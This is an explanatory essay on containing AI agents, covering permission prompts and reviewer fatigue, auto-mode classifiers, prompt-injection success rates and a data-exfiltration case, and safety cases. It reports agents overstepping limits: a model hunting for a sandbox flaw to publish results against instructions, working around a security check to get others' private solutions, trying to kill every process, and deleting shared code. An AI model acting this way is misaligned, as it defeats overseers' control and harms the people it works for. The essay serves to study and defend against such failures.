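At first, Claude Code let the agent read files freely and asked the user before the agent changed a file, ran a command or used the network. This suited developers, who can usually tell what a command will do. Cowork has a fixed boundary, and office workers choose only what goes inside it.

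Anthropic supervises its agents and also limits what they can do, so that an action the supervision misses does less damage. In April 2026 it decided not to release the model Claude Mythos Preview because the possible damage was too great. Claude Code comes with a ready-made container that is restrictive enough for the agent to work unattended.

The limits placed on agents have had flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three cases in which Claude Code processed a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the project, so a stranger's code could run without that agreement. Anthropic now delays this step until the user agrees. It found that established isolation software held up across its products, while the components it wrote itself failed. Established software can also fail, as the package service did in OpenAI's July incident.

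### What people approve

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic noticed signs of fatigue within weeks of the launch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers believed they were in a coding study. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too.

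Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful.

Users may find approval prompts hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 31 reports the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what it will delete. In 80 reports the user had allowed the agent to act without any prompt.

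Many people turn off permission prompts to avoid the interruptions. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

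Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole instead of checking each step. This can be a sensible way to supervise one agent, but it depends on the user noticing when the work goes wrong, which is harder with several agents or very complicated commands.

Users may pay more attention when they are asked less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger in plans. Approving a plan protects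 the user only if something keeps the agent to it.

### What automatic review adds and misses

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code. A classifier now makes most of the decisions that users previously made. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore cannot argue for an action, and a hidden instruction in a file cannot reach the classifier directly.

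Each action goes through a quick check that errs towards blocking. If this check flags the action, the classifier examines it again more carefully. The second stage cuts mistaken blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but raises the share of overeager actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, of which the classifier missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

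In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

The classifier still did much better than people in the experiment with paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. A careful reviewer who knows the system could catch more of the commands the classifier misses than these testers did, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

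Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and their choice may depend on the work they are doing.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

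If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which limits how long an agent can keep trying.

### When the sandbox works and the data still leaves

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's online service, so that address was on its allowlist. An outsider reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's account at the same service. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic had assumed that a trusted address was safe, although anyone could open an account there.

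The fix added a second check inside the virtual machine that allows requests to that address only if they use the credential issued for the current session. Files can no longer be sent to someone else's account by that route. The new check is more restrictive than a list of allowed addresses, but writing it required someone to understand what the service could do.

Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic now warns customers in its managed agents documentation that permission to connect to a destination covers all of it, and that a model's behaviour is not a security control. The department with the invoice agent should therefore find out what else the accounting service allows, such as exporting records or inviting new users. File storage, email and code hosting need particular care because strangers can usually have accounts there too.

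Cowork's isolation also prevented customers' security software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, which the software detected only as a single program. A company that has to show it monitors all its computers may therefore reject the product or ask for weaker isolation.

The event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards are least useful for leaks like Cowork's, because if a hidden instruction misleads the agent, the log may contain only a successful request that the agent was authorised to make. Anthropic therefore also inspects tool output before the model reads it, although this causes delays and misses some attacks.

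Users also need to know how a sandbox works before they can judge how far to trust it. Willison (2026) complains that sandboxing products are rarely documented well enough for that, and praises Anthropic's account as an exception.

### Prompt injection

In the Cowork leak, Claude followed an attacker's instructions as if they had come from its user. The attack exploited Claude's willingness to help and did not require the model to have bad intentions.

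Models have become much harder to hijack. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the Claude Opus 5 system card. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports later figures from a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan.

| Source of the figures | Model | Attacker succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
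| Opus 5 system card, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 system card, July 2026 | Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| Opus 5 system card, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan's tracker, late 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| Gray Swan's tracker, late 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

The two sets of figures may not be comparable because the attacks can differ. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test reported.

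Product safeguards also make a large difference. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that with Opus 5, the browser attacks failed in all 129 scenarios. But that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%.

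Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of the same attempts succeeded with OpenAI's automatic review, and 19.03% succeeded with full access and no review. OpenAI has since updated its review software, so the comparison may be out of date.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the system card also suggest that an attack's success depends a lot on the situation. A single attempt worked 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed in about 38% of cases, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Attacks probably fail nearly every time in some situations and succeed easily in others, so an attacker who finds a weak situation has good reason to use it again.

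Even a 2% success rate can be useful to an attacker with many targets. If someone sent 15 malicious messages to each of 1,000 companies and the benchmark rate applied, about 20 companies would have a hijacked agent. In a competition that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes helped design, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that they succeeded against every model. Schneier thinks preventing such attacks is impossible in the general case, but he accepts that developers are getting much better at blocking particular ones.

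### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures that involved no attacker. The model could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited group of staff and monitored its use.

In one task, the model had to improve the training of a small language model. It was told to post the results only to the company's internal chat, but the public benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing the results.

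Earlier models had given up on publishing when the sandbox blocked them, instead of continuing to look for a way out. This had made the sandbox look stronger than it was.

OpenAI soon withdrew the publication, but others had already read it, and six later record-setting entries credited the model's method. This disclosure did little harm, but withdrawing a published trade secret or a customer's data would have been just as ineffective.

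In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and told its user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that reviewing actions one at a time was not enough, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something no one would have approved.

The company paused internal use of the model and made four changes:

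- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of the work, and can pause a session and alert the user.
- It made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It did not publish the numbers. One missed action was an attempt to stop every program the model had permission to stop on its machine. The attempt failed only because the command timed out, so its low severity was partly due to luck.

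OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. On the day it published this account, its staff discovered that agents in a separate cybersecurity test held Hugging Face's credentials. That test had no monitors of this kind, so the improvements made elsewhere in the company had not protected it.

### Harm within the agent's authority

An agent that sends email, changes code or spends money needs the authority to do so. A company can narrow that authority with enforced limits, such as a spending cap or a list of approved recipients. But an agent can still make a foolish purchase under a £200 cap or send false information to an approved recipient. Within those limits, the company has to rely on the agent's judgement, on review and on being able to undo the result.

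Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the permitted workspace. Anthropic has seen the same behavior in its own agents, which have deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction and tried to restructure a live database. In each case the model was trying to be helpful.

Suppose an online shop lets an agent edit its code. The agent works on a separate copy with no customer data or access keys, and software prevents it from releasing changes, so it can only propose them. An engineer asks the agent to make the checkout page faster, and the agent removes a slow step that checks whether a discount belongs to the customer using it.

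The agent stayed within its boundaries, because editing the checkout code was its job. It may have misunderstood the check, or followed an instruction a stranger had hidden in a bug report. A sandbox would allow the edit in either case. Claude Code's auto mode would allow it too, because its classifier does not examine edits inside the project folder. Anthropic leaves those edits to version control, which records every change so people can inspect and reverse it.

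The shop now depends on its reviewers, who can also become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their detailed comments fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general relaxation of standards doesn't explain the rise, though better code from agents might explain some of it.

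Automated tests can help only if the agent hasn't changed them to match its mistake. The shop could add an enforced limit to the review by keeping some tests where the agent cannot edit them.

Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 changes a year, 20 of them have a serious flaw, and tests catch ten of those. Two flaws reach customers if reviewers catch 80% of the rest, but six do if reviewers are hurried and catch only 40%. Anthropic reports that auto mode users in teams and businesses complete about 25% more code changes, so a company that removes prompts may give its reviewers more to read.

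If the missing discount check gets through, the shop can restore the old code in minutes, but it may never recover the money it lost over the weekend. If the flaw had exposed customers' addresses, restoring the code would not have made them private again. Releasing each change to 1% of customers first would greatly reduce the harm, if someone noticed the problem before the full release.

Reversing the code also doesn't undo other actions the agent took while writing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that their effects may never appear in the code a reviewer sees. If the agent deleted a test database, the shop needs a separate backup to restore it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help users save their attention for the ones that can't. The shop could also bar the agent from editing the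 checkout code, but its engineers would then have to make every change there themselves.

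## How specialists and laboratories divide the work between boundary and model

A shop can stop its coding agent from releasing changes, but a person or a program still has to judge what the changes do. Specialists disagree about how much preventing harm should depend on the boundary and how much on the model. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* reports that cybersecurity practitioners largely blamed the 2026 incidents on companies that had neglected basic precautions, while the AI safety community largely saw a crisis of alignment, the work of making models act as people intend. OpenAI has since taken a position between the two.

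### The view that a properly built sandbox would have held

The chief executive of Coder argues in TechRadar that an escape from a badly built sandbox is weak evidence about the model. According to the article, many sandboxes lack the access controls and separated privileges that are common on company networks, and OpenAI's incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured one. Coder sells software for hosting the working environments of developers and AI agents, so its chief executive has a commercial interest in the argument. The chief executive nevertheless accepts that frontier models are good at hacking and can be dangerous.

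Willison (2026) quotes Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher who has worked at Fly.io, a cloud company that sells sandboxes. Ptacek believes that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped the way OpenAI's agents did and broken into most networks. "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes," he wrote. Running such a model in a copy of the July environment could test this. If it failed repeatedly where OpenAI's agents had succeeded, improvements in models since 2025 would explain more of the incident than Ptacek allows.

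Other facts suggest ordinary failures. The agent in the Hugging Face attack ran code in sandboxes hosted by the company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer told Reuters that a customer had left the sandboxes open to anyone on the internet, and that the agent had not compromised Modal's own isolation. Modal has an obvious interest in saying so, but the failure it describes is a misconfiguration. Anthropic reported that Claude had not deliberately tried to escape in any of the first three incidents it found.

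AI as Normal Technology agrees that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and argues that companies should be liable for what their agents do. But it doesn't consider thirty-year-old security methods enough for agents, and expects control to keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. A computer security expert interviewed for Harvard University's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) sees a need for regulation that balances safety and speed of development.

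The practitioners' claim is hard to test if people decide what "properly built" means after an escape, because they can then blame any escape on a poorly built sandbox. To test it, independent reviewers would have to approve a sandbox as properly built before an agent ran in it. An escape through a flaw they could not reasonably have known about would then count against the claim.

OpenAI's tests during its autumn pause came close to this. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the testing agents escaped from hardened virtual machines. But the agents also found misconfigured services, so a practitioner can still reply that the environment was unfinished.

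### The view that models will keep finding flaws

A more pessimistic view is that no realistic amount of engineering will remove every flaw, so containment depends on whether the model chooses to exploit one. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, says that a virtual machine won't contain an agent. He quotes the security company Trail of Bits, whose tester had expected the model GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape and was convinced by how it escaped and how often. The company blames the large attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach. Even a harmless feature such as a display adds to it.

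Trail of Bits wrote about an "off-the-shelf" virtual machine, so its result does not rule out a machine with most of its standard parts removed. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports researchers' broader claim that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

As models get better at escaping, they must try less often to keep the expected number of escapes the same. Suppose an agent tries to leave in 1 run in 10,000 and succeeds in 1 attempt in 1,000. If its successor succeeds in 1 attempt in 10, it must try in only 1 run in a million to match that escape rate. As success approaches certainty, the boundary stops almost no attempts, and containment depends on the model's restraint. Anthropic built Siren to measure that restraint, although the company treats good conduct as a supplement to a sound sandbox.

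Defenders can also use capable models to look for flaws, and a laboratory can search for months beforehand, whereas an agent has to find a flaw during its run. If successive rounds of testing on the same boundary, each with a stronger model and more computing power, found fewer and fewer new flaws (twelve, then five, then one, for example), that would count against the pessimistic view. A single round can't show such a trend.

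A model's restraint may not be enough to contain it either. In a proposal on superintelligence, the heads of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. A serious breach by a model with an excellent record in tests like Siren would also be evidence against relying on a model's conduct.

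### The view that neither is enough alone

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the July breach that a sandbox alone is not enough to hold a very capable model, and says the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment either. OpenAI therefore changes which safeguards it relies on most as a model moves from research to use by employees and then by the public. During training, when the company knows least about how the model behaves, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As access widens, alignment and controls in the surrounding product become more important. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage.

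OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, shows why the division of work between boundary and model has to shift. According to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, the default settings for a project let commands write in the project folder and read broadly elsewhere on the computer, but block network access. Restricting reading to the project folder would break many ordinary tools, but allowing broader reading may expose access keys in other folders.

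Codex could alter code that the user's programs later run outside the sandbox. The sandbox limits what Codex can reach, and OpenAI relies on training to make the model use that access as the user intended.

CoSAI adds authorisation as a control as important as containment. It recommends tying each action to the person it is for, the resource and the conditions, and letting authority narrow but never widen when one agent passes work to another. If the invoice agent asked a helper to read one attachment, the helper would get access to that attachment but not to the whole mailbox.

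Safeguards can also obstruct each other. Johann Rehberger, who studies attacks on agents, reported an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. In a few runs, according to Willison, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Rehberger recommends a sandbox, restricted network access and monitoring for any coding agent that works unattended. Trajectory Labs' attacks on auto mode had all failed, so his result also shows that passing a test may prove little.

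The advice to combine safeguards is hard to refute because it includes no prediction of how much each one contributes. A developer could measure this by switching the safeguards off one at a time in a closed test. If removing one hardly changed the number of escapes, or if several kept failing together, the combination would offer less protection than one would expect from the number of safeguards.

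### Green's question about connected agents

Green, a cryptography professor at Johns Hopkins University, wrote his essay on sandboxing mainly to assess other people's arguments. His account of how OpenAI missed early warnings and put a "band-aid" on the package service gives the practitioners plenty of support. He also thinks the known incidents may be only a small part of the total, because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites.

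But Green raises a problem that a better sandbox around each agent would not solve. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next. Green argues that agents could spread one as text, because an injected instruction can hijack an agent, which can then pass it to another. In OpenAI's environment, agents in separate sandboxes left messages in the package service that changed what other agents did. Green suggests that email, Slack and shared documents could carry such messages between people's personal agents. OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying instructions, though Green knows of no case outside a test.

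Whether such a worm grows depends on both the boundary and the model. Suppose each hijacked agent can send the text to ten others, and 15% of recipients obey it. Each hijacked agent then hijacks 1.5 more on average, and the worm spreads. It dies out if only 5% obey, or if each agent can reach only three others. Personal agents are useful largely because they can contact people, so a company may find it easier to lower the share that obey than to restrict contacts. A model that resists most injections still needs some limit on its contacts, because a worm can reach thousands of agents.

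### Safety cases

A laboratory has to decide from this evidence whether to run a model, and one way to do so is to make a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

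The main claim about the invoice agent might be that it will not cause a serious loss this year. The accounts department could support this claim in different ways.

| Argument | Claim | Main evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The agent lacks the skill to cause the loss | Tests that draw out its full capability | A more capable model, or a test that missed an ability |
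| Control | If the agent tried, a boundary or monitor would stop it in time | Attempted escapes and response drills | An unknown flaw, or a slow response |
| Trustworthiness | The agent could cause the loss but won't | Its conduct in many realistic situations | A rare lapse, or different conduct outside tests |

An argument from inability does not depend on the model's aims, because it would hold even if the model were hostile. An argument from trustworthiness requires evidence about what the model will do in situations nobody has tried. Containment supports an argument from control, because it makes a capable model unable to do certain things in one environment. That argument no longer holds once someone gives the model wider access.

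### Why independent arguments proved hard to make

Anthropic had hoped to use all of these arguments for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains that the plan was to build the case on three largely independent pillars, so that if one argument was wrong the others would still hold. In practice none was strong enough:

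- **Capability:** without monitoring, current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things".
- **Alignment:** Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out rare cases in which something in the context throws a model off its normal behaviour.
- **Control:** no frontier laboratory had all the infrastructure needed to make this argument compelling, and there were still difficult trade-offs with privacy and response time.

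The main difficulty was therefore that each argument was too weak to support the case, even if their failures were independent. If three independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. Without the capability argument, the chance that both remaining arguments are wrong is 1 in 100.

Anthropic listed nine ways in which its model could start a catastrophe, such as tampering with safety experiments or copying itself out of the company's systems. It gathered a few dozen smaller claims and wrote a couple of pages on why the risk from each route was low.

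This more detailed method exposed dependencies that three broad arguments might have hidden. A file permissions issue that nobody had been tracking mattered for two or three of the nine routes. An internal review team and METR both disagreed with parts of the analysis but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low.

Bowman prefers the term "risk report" to "safety case" because other industries base their safety cases on decades of failure statistics, which AI developers do not have. The 60-page report took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. By the time Anthropic published it, the model had been in public use for months. Bowman expects later reports to take less time because they can build on this one, and Anthropic has promised reports for all future models that advance the frontier.

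### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent reached an outside chatbot, OpenAI proposed using such arguments much earlier in development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

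The guidelines cover both the model and its surroundings. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers would:

- clean training data and avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task;
- track whether models recognise tests, with set levels that block further progress;
- have models from the current training run attack the sandbox and every service it can reach;
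- keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter;
- run live monitors that can alert staff and pause a run automatically.

They would also keep a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score its work, so that training does not teach the model to hide its plans from monitors.

The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not employees' or customers' use of finished models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that the proposal would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would put the company far ahead of current practice.

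A written case is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. OpenAI's case for the September run relied on a false assumption about internet access. Writing assumptions down is still useful, because staff then know they should stop the run if they discover that one is false.

Time may be a greater obstacle to safety cases than method. OpenAI wants documentation before a run continues, but Anthropic's first report took half a year. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had tested a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and decided not to release it. The company may therefore have to choose between shorter safety cases and a slower schedule. In November it said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

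Altman and Brockman's proposal would extend the idea to the whole industry. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this or how.

### Are boundary and disposition independent?

The sandbox and the model's conduct affect each other in training, which makes it harder to improve them separately and complicates all these arguments. If a hole in the sandbox leads to a higher reward, the model may learn to look for holes, as OpenAI's agents may have done. Anthropic says that cybersecurity evaluations especially favour persistence and creativity in probing the surroundings, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

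Closing holes in the boundary can improve the model as well as contain it, because the model no longer gains anything by probing. The improvement is limited, since legitimate hacking exercises reward much of the same persistence.

A strict sandbox can also hide a bad disposition. Suppose one model would use an obvious way out in 0.1% of runs and another in 30%. In a sandbox with no visible way out, both may finish 100,000 runs without an attempt. The developer could not tell from that record which model it had, and the difference would appear only when someone gave the model wider access. OpenAI's plan to train without the internet and widen access later carries this risk.

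AI as Normal Technology describes it as somewhat reassuring that agents' misbehaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. But many of those early warnings came from environments with security holes, and better sandboxes would have produced fewer. A laboratory that closes the holes needs to replace the warnings by recording attempts that the boundary blocks and running tests like Siren. If a model made far more attempts when it first got wider access than it had in those tests, the tests would have failed to reveal its disposition.

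Confidence in one safeguard can also make people less careful about the other. In *deepy's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum contributor deepy worried that better security might increase the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI seemed to intend its pause to last only until security improved, not until it had a stronger answer on alignment. OpenAI has since said it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which partly answers the concern.

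There is more evidence that companies neglect the boundary than that they neglect the model. AI as Normal Technology finds that alignment has received by far the most attention and investment, while companies left known control methods unused. It also acknowledges that earlier work by the same writers was too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

A model's good conduct can lead a company to remove limits, which is part of why Anthropic has widened its agents' access. If failures become ten times rarer but the new access makes each one twenty times as damaging, the expected harm doubles. The company may still decide that the agent's work is worth the risk, but it should count the wider access as a drawback of trusting the model.
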